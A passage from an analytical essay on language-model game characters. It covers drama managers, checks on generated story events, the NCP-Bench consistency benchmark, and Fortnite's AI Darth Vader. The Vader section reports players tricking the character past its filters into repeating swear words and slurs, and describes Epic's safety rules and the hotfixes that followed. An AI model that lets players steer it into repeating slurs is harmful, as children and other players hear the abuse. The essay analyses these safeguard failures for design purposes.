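The remaining fifth of the sessions still didn't finish, and Clerc and colleagues don't break down the reasons. Some searches may have found nothing. The repair also wouldn't start if the cake was in the river, because it starts only when no operation applies. Those sessions would run until they ran out of turns.

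### Characters without the author's plan

In the third design, language models play the other characters, each with a profile and a motivation. After the player's turn, the characters act in random order. A character can trigger an existing event, propose a new one in ordinary language, or wait. The language model converts a proposed event into an operation, which the game carries out only if its preconditions hold in the current state.

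Every event passed a check, yet the design scored 0.04 for author intent. The check tests only whether an event is possible now, not whether it leads towards the rescue or leaves the rescue possible. The characters have no reason to work towards the rescue either, because they choose actions based on the world state and their own profiles, and neither contains the author's waypoints. Mateas and Stern predicted this problem with autonomous characters in 2000.

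The author intent score also exaggerates the problem. It combines the islands rate with the share of operations that the author wrote, and any generated event lowers that share, even one the author would have welcomed. If Red proposes to pick flowers for her grandmother, the share falls as much as if she proposes to burn down the cottage. Since every character can act on every turn, generated events soon outnumber authored ones.

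This can't explain the whole result, though. If the two measures are weighted equally, an average of 0.04 means the sessions crossed at most 8 per cent of the authored waypoints. The characters might have improvised a rescue that the measure didn't count, but they almost never produced the one the author had asked for.

Player agency was highest in this design, at 0.68, because the manager never replaced the player's proposal with a random event. The score does not measure how much a proposal influences the story. If the hunter bars the cottage door and the wolf then invents a way in through the chimney, the hunter's proposal still counts as accepted.

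### When the same model writes the preconditions

The check is also weaker for generated operations than for authored ones, because the language model that turns the idea into an operation also selects the preconditions to test, rather than a person deciding what must be true.

Suppose the wolf is in the forest, the grandmother is in her cottage, and the wolf's agent proposes to swallow her. The model might write this operation:

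*Pre* = { (wolf, alive, true), (granny, alive, true) }
*Add* = { (granny, inside, wolf) }
*Del* = ∅

Both preconditions hold, so the game accepts the event and the wolf eats the grandmother from the other side of the forest. The model's event lacks the condition that they must be in the same place. It also doesn't delete the fact that the grandmother is in her cottage, so the game now places her both there and inside the wolf. If Red brings the cake to the cottage, she can hand it over, because the authored operation only requires them to be in the same room. The goal is then true, and the session counts as completed even though the wolf has eaten the grandmother.

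The check *Pre* ⊆ *w* can only catch violations of preconditions that the model included. An operation with no preconditions would pass in every state, because the empty set is a subset of any *w*. Monte Carlo repair may even favour events with missing preconditions, because they are possible in more states and so can help more continuations reach the goal and earn more reward.

Clerc and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5 mini made errors like these. The nearest figures come from *STORY2GAME* (Zhou, Basavatia and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, to write new actions for a text adventure whenever a player tried something unforeseen. Of the 90 actions tested, about 80 per cent produced working code, but only about 60 per cent did what a person would expect, so roughly a quarter of the actions with working code were wrong. For instance, a faulty version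 of "drop the bag" could label the bag as dropped but leave it in the player's inventory, so it would follow the player from room to room. Current models would probably do better.

New facts also create a problem because existing actions don't refer to them. If a generated event breaks a bridge, an authored action for crossing it won't check whether the bridge is broken. Zhou and colleagues had the model review the existing actions whenever a new property appeared and add preconditions where they seemed relevant. They warn that a new action can still make the story impossible to finish.

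Outside checks catch some of these errors. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that models still often write operations with faulty syntax or inconsistent meanings, such as using both "clear" and "free" for the same property of a tile. An operation that makes a tile "free" then does nothing for one that needs it to be "clear". The paper's system looks for such errors in each action, then has ordinary planning programs try to solve a sample problem. The operations pass the test if a planner finds a solution. This helps detect missing effects, since the goal may be out of reach without them. It is poor at detecting missing preconditions, because leaving them out makes solutions easier to find. For example, a planner could still find a solution if the wolf were able to eat someone from a distance.

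An author could catch that error with a few rules that apply to every operation, whoever wrote it. For example, a character can be in only one place at a time, and nobody can eat someone in another room. Ordinary code could test each generated operation against these rules before adding it to the game. The author would still have to think of the rules, but a few could cover many events.

### People who felt both free and guided

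Clerc and colleagues present freedom and control as competing, though their own autonomous characters scored highest on both. Fisher, Siler and Ware found no such conflict in a study with people, *Structure, Agency, and Improvisation in Human-Led Digital Interactive Narrative Exercises*. They paired students in a game development class to play a story about a stolen crown. One student played the Adventurer, and the other was the game master, who controlled the remaining characters and could make attacks and thefts fail, much as an experience manager can. The partners were anonymous and could communicate only through actions in the game.

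During play, the game master and the player each rated how far every action seemed important to the story (structure) and how free they felt to make meaningful choices (agency). Twenty-five students took part, and 30 sessions produced usable ratings. In both roles, people who gave higher final ratings for structure also tended to give higher ones for agency, with a rank correlation of about 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. The partners' ratings had no clear relationship to each other, so a game master's feeling of control did not reliably predict whether the player felt free or constrained.

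The correlation doesn't prove that structure makes people feel free, because a player who is enjoying the game may give high marks to everything. But the individual sessions show that counts of accepted actions can be a poor measure of how much agency players feel. One player reported a positive sense of agency after making only a single journey in the whole story. Another killed every other character, collected every item and took the throne, which would have scored well on acceptance rate, yet reported no agency at all. Earlier in that session, an alchemist had stolen the key the player had just bought, and a guard had picked up the crown before the player could. The player lost interest in the quest and started causing trouble.

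Refusals didn't have to spoil the experience either. Fisher and colleagues borrow from improvised theatre the idea that every action is an offer a partner can build on. If the game master makes a theft fail, the story now contains an attempted theft, and a guard can arrest the thief. Players' sense of agency often recovered quickly after a refusal if they had another way forward, but it fell when their partner ignored or undid what they had contributed. A manager could therefore do more for the player by following up a refused action than by accepting a few more actions that lead nowhere, but none of Clerc and colleagues' measures would detect the difference.

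### GPT-5 mini as the hunter

No people played either version of Little Red Riding Hood, and the comparison covers a single story, as both papers acknowledge. The 100 sessions also give less precision than the stopping rule suggests. The researchers stopped when another session changed the running averages by less than 0.005. But one session can never move an average over 100 sessions by more than 0.01, so the averages would seem stable by about then, however uncertain they were. For a completion rate of 0.52, the usual margin of error is about plus or minus ten percentage points. The large effects, including the improvement from repair and the collapse in author intent, are too big to be explained by that error, but the small gap in robustness between the open manager and the autonomous characters could easily be chance.

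Replacing the hunter with a language model probably matters more. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. GPT-5 mini scored 71.5 for resemblance to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated customers were generally too cooperative, gave too much information at once and seldom complained. The program serving them succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with a simulated customer. GPT-5 mini's overall score fell when the researchers prompted it to behave more like a person.

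Shopping for flights isn't much like playing this story, so the gap may be a quite different size here. But if GPT-5 mini is as cooperative when it plays the hunter, the completion rates are probably too high. The same model both wrote and interpreted the hunter's commands, which may have avoided misunderstandings that a person's typing would cause. Many people also know the fairy tale well and might shoot the wolf in the first minute to see how the game responds.

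## NCP-Bench: how long models keep to a story's facts and rules

Clerc and colleagues counted accepted actions, events, waypoints and endings, but did not check whether the text the player read agreed with the world state. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* One language model narrated a story for up to 100 turns while a second played a difficult player. In separate calls, the second model also served as the auditor, checking the narrator's output against recorded facts and rules. By turn 20, the best narrator, GPT-5.2, had contradicted a fact, broken a plot rule or ignored the player in 58 of 100 stories.

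### A film as facts, steps and rules

The NCP-Bench test is named after "narrative commitment preservation". Its 100 stories come from film synopses, and in each one the player takes the part of a character from the film. Language models drafted a specification for each story, and people then checked and corrected it.

The specification starts with a *fact ledger*, a list of sentences that are currently true in the story. In the *Iron Man* story, where the player is the arms maker Tony Stark, the ledger records that he is at a demonstration in Afghanistan and has not started building powered armour. It includes such negative facts because a model might not infer anything from a missing entry. The ledger begins with about 17 facts on average, all of which the player's character could know, and it changes during play.

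The specification also lists the main plot steps in order, about 15 per film. Each step has an event that starts it and a lasting change that completes it.

Finally, there are about 12 *commitments*, fixed rules about how the story may develop. An *invariant* must stay true for part of the story. For example, Stark's captors must not find out about the armour too early. An *ordering* commitment requires one event to come before another. Stark, for instance, has to do forced labour in the captors' workshop before he secretly builds the armour there. An *achievement* is an event that must happen for the story to succeed, such as the player obtaining a piece of evidence.

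Each commitment has a condition that satisfies it and a condition that violates it, both written in plain language. Ordinary code can't test these conditions the way it tests an authored precondition, so a language model has to read the text and decide whether they are met. The model can overlook a violation, just as Dramamancer's model can overlook a trigger.

### One turn of the audit

Ma and colleagues illustrate the audit with an invented failure. On the first turn, the player announces that he is activating his armour and flying away from the desert base. This is only a proposal, as in Clerc and colleagues' systems, and the narrator may refuse it if the reply acknowledges the attempt and explains the result. Suppose the narrator instead describes the thrusters igniting and Stark soaring into the night. The program then takes these steps:

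1. The auditor lists the changes the reply would make to the ledger, such as Stark wearing the armour.
2. It checks the reply for conflicts. Stark can't have working armour if he hasn't started building it, so there is a fact conflict. The reply also skips the forced labour, which breaks the ordering commitment. It doesn't ignore the player, so there is no player-input conflict.
3. A further call to the model reviews these findings and removes any that the text doesn't support.
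4. At least one conflict survives the review, so the run ends and the ledger stays as it was.

If the narrator had written that Stark reaches for a switch on his chest, finds only a shirt button, and gets an odd look from a soldier, the reply would probably have passed. The program would then have added any lasting changes to the ledger, checked whether the current plot step was complete, and checked which commitments the story had satisfied. A run ends when there is a conflict, the story has met all its achievement commitments, or 100 turns have passed.

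The auditor is instructed not to treat a character's statement automatically as fact. So if Marta falsely claimed to have thrown the key in the river, the ledger should still show that she has it. But the player would hear the lie, and the audit might find nothing wrong.

### The narrator had the facts in front of it

On every turn, the narrator's prompt contains the current ledger, the commitments, the current plot step, the narrator's earlier replies and the player's latest input. The appendices are inconsistent about whether it also contains the later plot steps.

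The narrator contradicted facts that were in its prompt. Ma and colleagues suggest that models fail partly because they have to reconstruct the state of the world from the dialogue, but the narrator didn't have to do that here. In the *Alien* story, the ledger placed Captain Dallas on the bridge. The narrator wrote that he was standing in the doorway and said he wasn't on the bridge, but didn't describe how he had got there. A developer who puts the world state into a character's prompt should still expect some replies to contradict it.

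The prompt may have caused some of the other failures. It makes advancing the current plot step the highest priority, above doing what the player asks, but the auditor penalises replies that disregard the player. In *From Russia with Love*, the player sends a message, but the narrator has him delete it unsent. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate of player-input conflicts, perhaps because it followed the prompt's priority too closely.

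The commitments also mention events that haven't happened yet, which makes secrets harder to keep. In *Toy Story*, the narrator named Buzz Lightyear before Woody had heard of him. SNAP's method of hiding later scenes might have prevented this, but the films were probably in the models' training data, which wouldn't be true of an original story. In *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, the narrator used Indiana Jones's famous line about snakes too early.

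### How long six models lasted

The table gives the average length of a run, the share of runs with each kind of conflict, and how much of the plot the story had covered when the run ended. A single reply can contain several kinds of conflict, so the percentages in a row can add up to more than 100.

| Narrator | Turns | Fact conflict | Commitment conflict | Player-input conflict | Plot covered |
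|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.8 | 64% | 32% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 68% | 33% | 26% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55% | 32% | 23% | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.9 | 65% | 47% | 12% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 | 66% | 54% | 11% | 10% |

Only 21 of the 600 runs (3.5 per cent) lasted 100 turns. Even fewer met all the story's achievement commitments without a conflict; the number was in single digits, according to an online summary of *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*

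A model can last many turns without advancing the plot. GPT-5.2 covered about one and a half of 15 plot steps in 33 turns, while DeepSeek-V3.2 covered more in half as many turns. A narrator that kept Stark chatting at the demonstration for 100 turns would have a perfect survival record without telling the story. In a pilot test, a human author narrated *Iron Man* for the difficult player and completed all 13 steps in 19 turns. GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns on the same story but covered only one step. This single trial can't establish a human average, but it shows that the task is possible.

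### Does the risk stay the same?

If a narrator has the same chance *p* of a conflict on every turn, the share of stories still intact after *n* turns is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For GPT-5.2,

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.42, so *p* ≈ 0.042

That is a failure rate of about 4.2 per cent per turn. At that rate, about 1.3 per cent of the stories (0.42⁵) would be intact after 100 turns, and the average run would last 23 turns.

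GPT-5.2's risk of failure per turn was evidently higher at the start than later on. Its 100 runs averaged 33 turns, for a total of 3,292. The 58 runs that failed by turn 20 account for at most 58 × 20 = 1,160 of those turns, so the other 42 must have lasted at least 51 turns on average. That is 31 more after turn 20, whereas a constant risk would have given them about 23 more. GPT-5.2's conflict percentages also add up to only 95, so about five or more of its runs must have ended without a conflict, compared with the one expected under a constant risk.

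A risk of failure that falls as a story goes on doesn't necessarily mean that the narrator is becoming more reliable. Researchers have had a similar debate about AI agents that carry out long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, but later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that it probably falls. However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that a falling overall risk can come entirely from differences between tasks.

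For example, suppose that the risk is 10 per cent per turn in half of the films and 1.5 per cent in the other half, and never changes within a film. After 20 turns, 43 per cent of the stories would be intact, and after 100 turns 11 per cent. The average run would last 31 turns. These figures are close to GPT-5.2's. The overall risk falls even though the narrator doesn't improve in any story, because the difficult films drop out first.

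Each model narrated each film only once, so the published results can't separate the two explanations. Zhao shows that repeated runs of the same task can help separate them, though only under further assumptions. The risk might even rise within each story. In Zhao's experiments, models did worse on the same opening steps when the whole task was longer, and longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. A story's ledger can also grow during play. If the growing ledger is the main problem, a developer should shorten it, but if a few stories are unusually difficult, it would be better to find and rewrite them.

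### Cooperative players and better memory

In the main test, the model that played the player had instructions to cause trouble, for instance by accusing a suspect before there was any evidence or trying to skip ahead. It could use only what the player's character had seen. Ma and colleagues also ran GPT-4o mini with a cooperative player, and with the difficult player and an added memory system called HiAgent. GPT-5.4 mini was the auditor in all three versions. The figures in brackets are conflicts per 100 turns, calculated from the published averages:

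| Version | Turns | Fact conflict | Commitment conflict | Player-input conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult player | 22 | 60% (2.7) | 26% (1.2) | 13% (0.6) |
| Cooperative player | 46 | 56% (1.2) | 9% (0.2) | 18% (0.4) |
| Difficult player, added memory | 30 | 59% (2.0) | 4% (0.1) | 38% (1.3) |

Runs lasted twice as long with the cooperative player, but 81 of the 100 still ended in conflict. The share of runs with a fact conflict barely changed, even though longer runs give the narrator more chances to make a mistake. The rate of fact conflicts per turn more than halved, which suggests that the player's behaviour does affect them. Player-input conflicts rose, but their rate per turn fell, so the longer runs are enough to explain the rise. Ma and colleagues instead suggest that these conflicts rose because cooperative players give the narrator more to acknowledge.

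The added memory nearly eliminated commitment conflicts, but the narrator ignored the player about twice as often per turn. Ma and colleagues think this happened because HiAgent compresses the player's actions into summaries and loses the details. This is a bad trade for a game because Fisher and colleagues found that players lost their sense of agency when a partner ignored their contributions. Those players would probably have noticed being ignored more quickly than a plot event in the wrong order.

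### Newer models

GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and the published results don't include the models that have since replaced it. A recent test of consistency on much simpler tasks gives some idea of how much those models have improved. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that most people find easy but that at least one earlier model got wrong. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions.

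The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, a model passes a group only if it answers each of the four versions correctly four times. The five best passed 86 per cent of the groups on average, and the top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92 per cent.

GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer 2.2 per cent of the time. If those errors had been independent, it would have passed only 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70 per cent of the groups. It did much better because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. A narrator could likewise handle most scenes reliably and fail repeatedly in a few. If so, a developer would learn more from replaying the same scene many times than from playing many scenes once.

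Current models would probably keep to a story's facts and rules for longer than GPT-5.2 did on NCP-Bench. About three quarters of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test came from misreading images, and a text narrator doesn't have to read images. On text alone, the nine best models passed 83 to 97 per cent of the groups. However, each question was separate, with no history to keep consistent and nobody trying to change the facts.

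In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model gave the standard solution to a puzzle that the researchers had altered, or accepted a false premise. A model makes the same kind of mistake when it lets Stark fly away in armour he hasn't built. More reasoning before each answer can help a lot. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 98 per cent of the groups on mathematical and symbolic tasks at high reasoning effort and 55 per cent at low effort. In a game, though, the player has to wait while the model reasons.

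Models may also still have trouble getting plot events right in long stories. *NarrativeWorldBench* tested 21 models on serial audio dramas. The leading commercial models scored about 0.8 out of 1 for this, but 0.2 lower when the story ran to 200 episodes.

### What the auditor didn't catch

All of NCP-Bench's figures depend on the auditor, which in the main test was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ma and colleagues repeated the test of GPT-4o mini with two other auditors. The share of runs with fact conflicts stayed between 60 and 67 per cent, but the share with commitment conflicts ranged from 26 to 41 per cent. The strictest auditor found a conflict in every run, while each of the other two found none in five runs. The totals are similar enough to support the general result, but they don't show whether the auditors would flag the same replies.

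The auditor is usually right when it reports a conflict. Human experts reviewed the final results of GPT-4o mini's 100 runs, disputed four of the 64 fact conflicts, and found no mistakes in the other two categories.

The paper gives no figure for how often the auditor misses a conflict. To measure this, people would have to read a sample of the nearly 2,400 replies by GPT-4o mini that passed the audit. The audit's design probably makes misses more common, since the second check can remove a conflict that the first one found but never reviews a reply that passed. A miss can also damage the ledger. If the auditor records a false statement as a fact, a later reply that states the truth may count as a conflict.

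If the auditor caught 80 per cent of conflicts, GPT-5.2's true failure rate over the first 20 turns would be about 0.042 / 0.8 = 5.3 per cent per turn. Only 34 per cent of its stories would then be intact after 20 turns, rather than 42 per cent.

*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured misses on a related task, in which 22 models judged whether a player's action in a horror role-playing game required a dice roll. On average, the models waived 9 per cent of the required rolls. They were most easily misled when the player gave a reason that sounded logical but had no bearing on the rule. GPT-5.4 did worse than the older GPT-5, although GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 improved on the models before them. An auditor's task is harder because it has to compare a whole reply with dozens of facts and rules.

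Checks miss some errors because nobody has recorded the relevant fact. In the system described in *Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026), code checks every proposed change to the world state against fixed rules, but nothing checks the prose. During a 24-turn session, a character's missing finger moved from one hand to the other. The world state had no entry for the finger, so the code had nothing to check. An auditor with a ledger would also miss the error unless the ledger had an entry for the finger.

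### Letting the narrator try again

NCP-Bench's auditor ends the run as soon as it confirms a conflict. The results therefore describe narrators that had an up-to-date list of facts but no supervisor. A drama manager could instead reject the conflicting reply and have the narrator write another before the player saw it.

With the assumed figures above, the narrator makes a mistake in 5.3 per cent of its replies and the auditor catches 80 per cent of them. If rewrites are no worse than first drafts, about 1.1 per cent of the replies that reach the player would contain an unnoticed conflict. This would be a great improvement. About 80 per cent of stories would still be free of contradictions after 20 turns, but only 33 per cent after 100. To raise the 100-turn figure to 90 per cent, the rate of unnoticed conflicts would have to fall to about one reply in 1,000.

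*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a checker of this kind on stories without a player. The system writes one scene at a time. For each scene it lists what must be true beforehand, what must change and what must not happen, and checks the draft against the list. If the draft fails, a language model rewrites the faulty sentences and the system checks the scene again. A scene that still fails after a limited number of attempts doesn't enter the story's memory.

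Li and colleagues measured the results with a test from *Lost in Stories* (2026), in which a language model looks for contradictions and must cite evidence from the text for each one. In stories with a target length of 3,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's error density was 87 per cent lower with ConWriter than with direct writing, and Qwen3.5-Plus's was 79 per cent lower. GPT-5.4 nano had no detected errors with either method. The comparison used only 20 stories per model and tested ConWriter's planning and memory together with its rewriting. The improvement could be smaller when a player adds something unexpected on every turn.

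Checking only the player's input isn't enough. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) describes a game master in which one model judges the player's proposed action before another narrates the result. Nine experienced players tried it with older models. All had actions rejected, and six thought the rejections were mostly legitimate. But six said the check was fairly easy to get around, and eight encountered strange behaviour. An input filter would have rejected Stark's flight in the armour but couldn't have stopped the narrator from moving Dallas off the bridge.

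ConWriter can also take as long as it needs, because nobody is waiting for the next scene. In a game, each audit and rewrite adds to the delay before a character answers, and the last permitted rewrite may still fail the audit. If it does, the game needs a line a writer approved in advance. That line has to suit almost any moment, so it will probably sound like the vague replies Trip and Grace use to deflect remarks they can't interpret.

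## Fortnite's Darth Vader: a language-model character in front of the public

Researchers usually test language-model characters with a few dozen volunteers or a simulated player. On 16 May 2025, Epic Games put one into *Fortnite*, an online shooting game with millions of players, many of them children. The character was Darth Vader, the villain of the *Star Wars* films. The first player to recruit him in a match gained him as a companion for their whole squad. Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025) invited squads to take turns asking him about the Force, the Galactic Empire or tactics for the end of the match. Players pressed a button and spoke into their microphones, and he answered aloud.

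Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated Vader's replies, and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 converted them to speech in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had voiced Vader in the films and died in 2024. Disney, which owns *Star Wars*, stressed that the companies had worked closely with Jones's family. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) reported that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA still filed a complaint, because nobody had negotiated with it about replacing the actors who used to imitate Vader in games.

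In Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*, an Epic representative described "system instructions and filters" meant to prevent replies that broke the game's community rules or could harm players. If a player kept trying to get around these safeguards, Vader would eventually leave the squad, and the player couldn't recruit him again in that session. Children under 13, or under their country's age of digital consent if that was higher, needed a parent's permission, which the game prompted them to get, according to WDWNT's *Epic Games Adds Darth Vader Coversational AI Feature to Fortnite* (2025). Players could report anything Vader said, but Epic did not store recordings or transcripts.

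People who searched the game's files found more specific rules. GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025) reported that Vader was to avoid sexual or romantic language and "never say or repeat any offensive word". Kotaku mentioned bans on discussing gambling and V-Bucks, the currency players buy with real money. These details come from leaks, but they fit what Epic said publicly.

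### Four hours on a Friday morning

Vader went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time. By 8:30, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader and—surprise—players immediately tricked him* (2025), people were sharing a clip in which the streamer Loserfruit swore at him and he repeated the word. Forty minutes later, another clip showed him using a homophobic slur. At 11:19 Epic said it had pushed a hotfix, a small change to the running game, and that this "shouldn't happen again".

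Epic also said that it had pushed the hotfix within 30 minutes of the swearing. That would put the fix at about nine o'clock, before the clip with the slur appeared, although the players may have recorded the clip earlier. GamesRadar+ raised the possibility that someone had edited it, but *Fortnite*'s official account replied that Vader had been responding to the player's prompt and that Epic had now fixed this too, which largely confirms that the clip was real. PinkNews also lists racist slurs and remarks about pornography, and Kotaku reported that players kept getting slurs from Vader after the first patch.

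Half an hour is a fast response, but a hotfix can only address breaches the developer knows about, and a great many people were looking for new ones. Since Epic kept no transcripts, it presumably learned of breaches from reports and public clips.

Some of Vader's awkward lines broke no obvious rule. One player claimed to have asked him whether he spoke Spanish, and he called it a useful language for smugglers. In another clip in Game File's report, he stood near a licensed Jeep and said he saw "little purpose in it". A writer might have given Vader either line, but probably not in a game that sells partnerships to car makers.

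### In character and against the rules

Loserfruit had sworn while asking Vader what he was eating. After what Kotaku called "a short pause", he repeated the swear word and added, "such vulgarity does not become you". The reply is rather good characterisation, because a pompous villain might well object to bad language and would naturally quote the offending word, but it is also exactly what the leaked rule prohibited.

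As far as anyone outside Epic knows, Vader had no drama manager. Epic described instructions and filters, not a program that tracked a story, and a *Fortnite* match has little plot to track. A drama manager probably wouldn't have prevented the line. A director like the one in IBSEN would have checked whether the reply suited Vader and kept the scene going, and the rebuke does both. The director might even have instructed Vader to scold the player.

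A supervisor that steers a story needs a record of what has happened, an aim, and several moves that might achieve it. It can wait for a good moment and try again after a failure. A supervisor that forbids content needs a definition of what is forbidden, access to every reply before the player hears it, the power to stop a reply, and something else for the character to say, but it doesn't have to know where the plot is going.

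The two tasks also respond differently to repetition. Suppose an author wants Vader to mention a hidden bunker before the match ends, and he does so 60 per cent of the time when the manager instructs him to. If the manager can try three times, the chance that he mentions it at least once is

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94

Suppose that the model breaks a content rule once in 10,000 replies, and that a checker misses one breach in 100. One reply in a million would then break the rule and reach a player. Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games*, imagine a game with a million daily players who each have 50 exchanges with a character, or 50 million replies a day. About 50 breaches a day would reach players in that game, and more if players were trying to cause them. Occasional failures are acceptable when the aim is to steer, but a single clip of Vader using a slur made the news.

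A list of banned words should have stopped the swear word, and Epic didn't explain in its statements why its filters let it through. Epic also wanted to prevent Vader from encouraging real-world violence, which is harder to check for because he was a companion in a shooting game, where "finish them" is ordinary tactical advice. The same words could be unacceptable if a player had just been talking about classmates, so a filter for this rule would have to check the conversation as well as the reply.

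### Thirty-seven papers with instructions and two with guardrails

Researchers have mostly relied on the kind of control that failed here. Mian and colleagues examined 42 papers on language-model characters and similar agents, published between 2023 and 2026. In 37 of them, the safety measure was an instruction about the character's persona or role. Only two described guardrails that the researchers had built to operate while the game runs. One was about a game that teaches children about safety, and its developers had not tested it against people trying to break it.

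The survey's search left out industry reports, so its figures don't describe commercial practice. Epic, for instance, did have filters. More than half of the papers also concern simulations or agents that play *Minecraft*, where swearing isn't a concern. Even so, 55 per cent of the papers about characters that players meet dealt with safety, only slightly more than the 50 per cent among the rest. Players of *Vaudeville*, a mystery game in the survey, had already shared tricks that worked on its characters, as *Fortnite*'s players later did on a larger scale. Mian and colleagues conclude that studios can't guarantee a content rating for a game whose characters can say almost anything.

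Speed is a further obstacle. Only seven of the 42 papers gave measured response times, and for large models running in the cloud these ranged from about 2.6 to 15 seconds. Game designers usually want a response in under a second. In the game with the 15-second wait, 40 per cent of participants complained about the delay. The 2.6-second figure is for a system in which the model writes code for the game rather than conversation. A closer comparison is a virtual-reality system that took 5.2 seconds for an ordinary exchange, mostly because one of its models had to interpret an image of the scene first. All of these measurements used GPT-4 or related models, which are now old, and current small models are faster. But Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (April 2026) says that Epic's characters still responded more slowly than the company wanted.

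### What a check adds to a spoken reply

If the game checks a complete reply before the character speaks, the player waits for

silence = time to write the reply + time to check it + time to start the voice

With the slow models in the survey, a check that took as long as the reply would double the wait, from 2.6 seconds to 5.2 or from 15 seconds to 30. A faster system can hide part of the delay. In an invented example, the language model finishes its first sentence 0.6 seconds after the player stops talking, and the whole reply after 1.5 seconds. A check takes 0.4 seconds, and the voice needs 0.3 seconds to start.

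Without a check, Vader can start speaking as soon as the first sentence is ready, after 0.9 seconds. If the game checks the whole reply first, he starts after 2.2 seconds, because waiting for the remaining sentences adds 0.9 seconds and the check adds 0.4. As a compromise, the game can check one sentence at a time. Vader then starts after 1.3 seconds, and the game checks the later sentences while he speaks.

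| When the check happens | Silence before Vader speaks | What the player hears if the reply is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Before speech, whole reply | 2.2 seconds | Nothing from it, unless the checker misses the fault |
| Before speech, sentence by sentence | 1.3 seconds | Any earlier sentences that passed |
| After speech | 0.9 seconds | All of it |
| Before release, on stored lines | The time it takes to choose a line | Only lines that a person has approved |

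Checking each sentence separately can miss an offensive meaning that builds up over two sentences that are harmless alone, and it may force Vader to break off in the middle of a reply. If the first sentence fails, writing and checking a new one takes another second, so he starts speaking after 2.3 seconds. By then, a player in a firefight may no longer care about the answer.

Checking a line after Vader speaks adds no delay, and it can still end the conversation, make Vader leave the squad, and show the developers what to fix. That may be enough for a rule such as the ban on discussing V-Bucks, where one breach does little harm. But it is too late for a slur, because the squad has already heard it and may be broadcasting it. Checking before he speaks is therefore worth the delay for the worst content, although the checker will miss some of it, as the auditor in NCP-Bench presumably missed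 some conflicts.

Lines approved in advance limit what a character can say, as *Façade*'s recordings do, and a language model can help write them. In BPST, a system in Mian and colleagues' survey, a model writes several versions of each line in different emotional tones before release. During play, a simple program picks a version in less than a second, based on how the player is responding. Somebody still has to read every version, but 1,000 lines in five tones make 5,000 versions, which an editor can get through. The drawback is that the character can only discuss what the writers expected.

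A developer can also combine the methods, since some moments are easy to foresee, and people were certain to swear at Darth Vader. While the language model was writing its reply, ordinary code could have checked the player's words against a list, found the swear word, and played a stored rebuke instead. The rebuke that caused the trouble would have been suitable if Vader hadn't quoted the swear word in it. Writers could have prepared a dozen like it so that he didn't repeat himself. This wouldn't have prevented the slurs that followed more innocent-looking questions, because the program has to check the answer to catch those.

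### Epic's later characters

*LEGO Fortnite* later gained two characters, Slurp Leviathan and Noir, that used the same technology but couldn't hear the player. According to Brick Fanatics' *LEGO Fortnite introduces AI-voiced characters in Brick Life*, they reacted only to things like gifts and dance moves. Players could no longer give them words to repeat, but within days a clip appeared in which Noir seemed to swear at somebody's dance. The game's official account replied that he had said "funk" and hadn't pronounced the "n" properly. If that is true, a check on the text would have found nothing wrong, because the voice model mispronounced an acceptable word. Somebody would have had to check the audio, which is easy with stored lines but slow during play.

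Epic also shared the technology with creators, who build their own games, called islands, inside *Fortnite*. It announced this in *State of Unreal 2025 Highlights for Fortnite Creators* (2025), released a test version in April 2026, and let creators publish islands with language-model characters from 30 July 2026. Creators write a description of the character and choose a voice. They may not build characters that give medical or mental-health guidance or play romantic partners, and Epic can ban those who try to get around its safety systems.

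Epic Games has kept tighter control over its own characters. According to its *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026), 36 of them come with a ready-made personality and a voice based on recordings by actors who agreed to this use. Creators can't edit 17 of these, including the banana character Peely. Epic's *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* also prohibits language-model characters on brand islands, where a bad line could embarrass another company as well as Epic. Players can still say whatever they like to the characters that creators can't edit.

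According to Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, by late November 2026 Epic was hosting the language models itself instead of using Google's service, and had added "safety layers and filters". Here too, content rules differ from story goals. If a player mentions thoughts of self-harm, the character directs them to professional help, whatever its personality and whatever is happening in the game. When a player reports a character, Epic now receives a text log of the exchange, so it no longer needs someone to have filmed it. Epic hasn't published how often its filters fail, so it is hard to tell how much safer these characters are than Vader was.

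### Letting the game's own code open the gate

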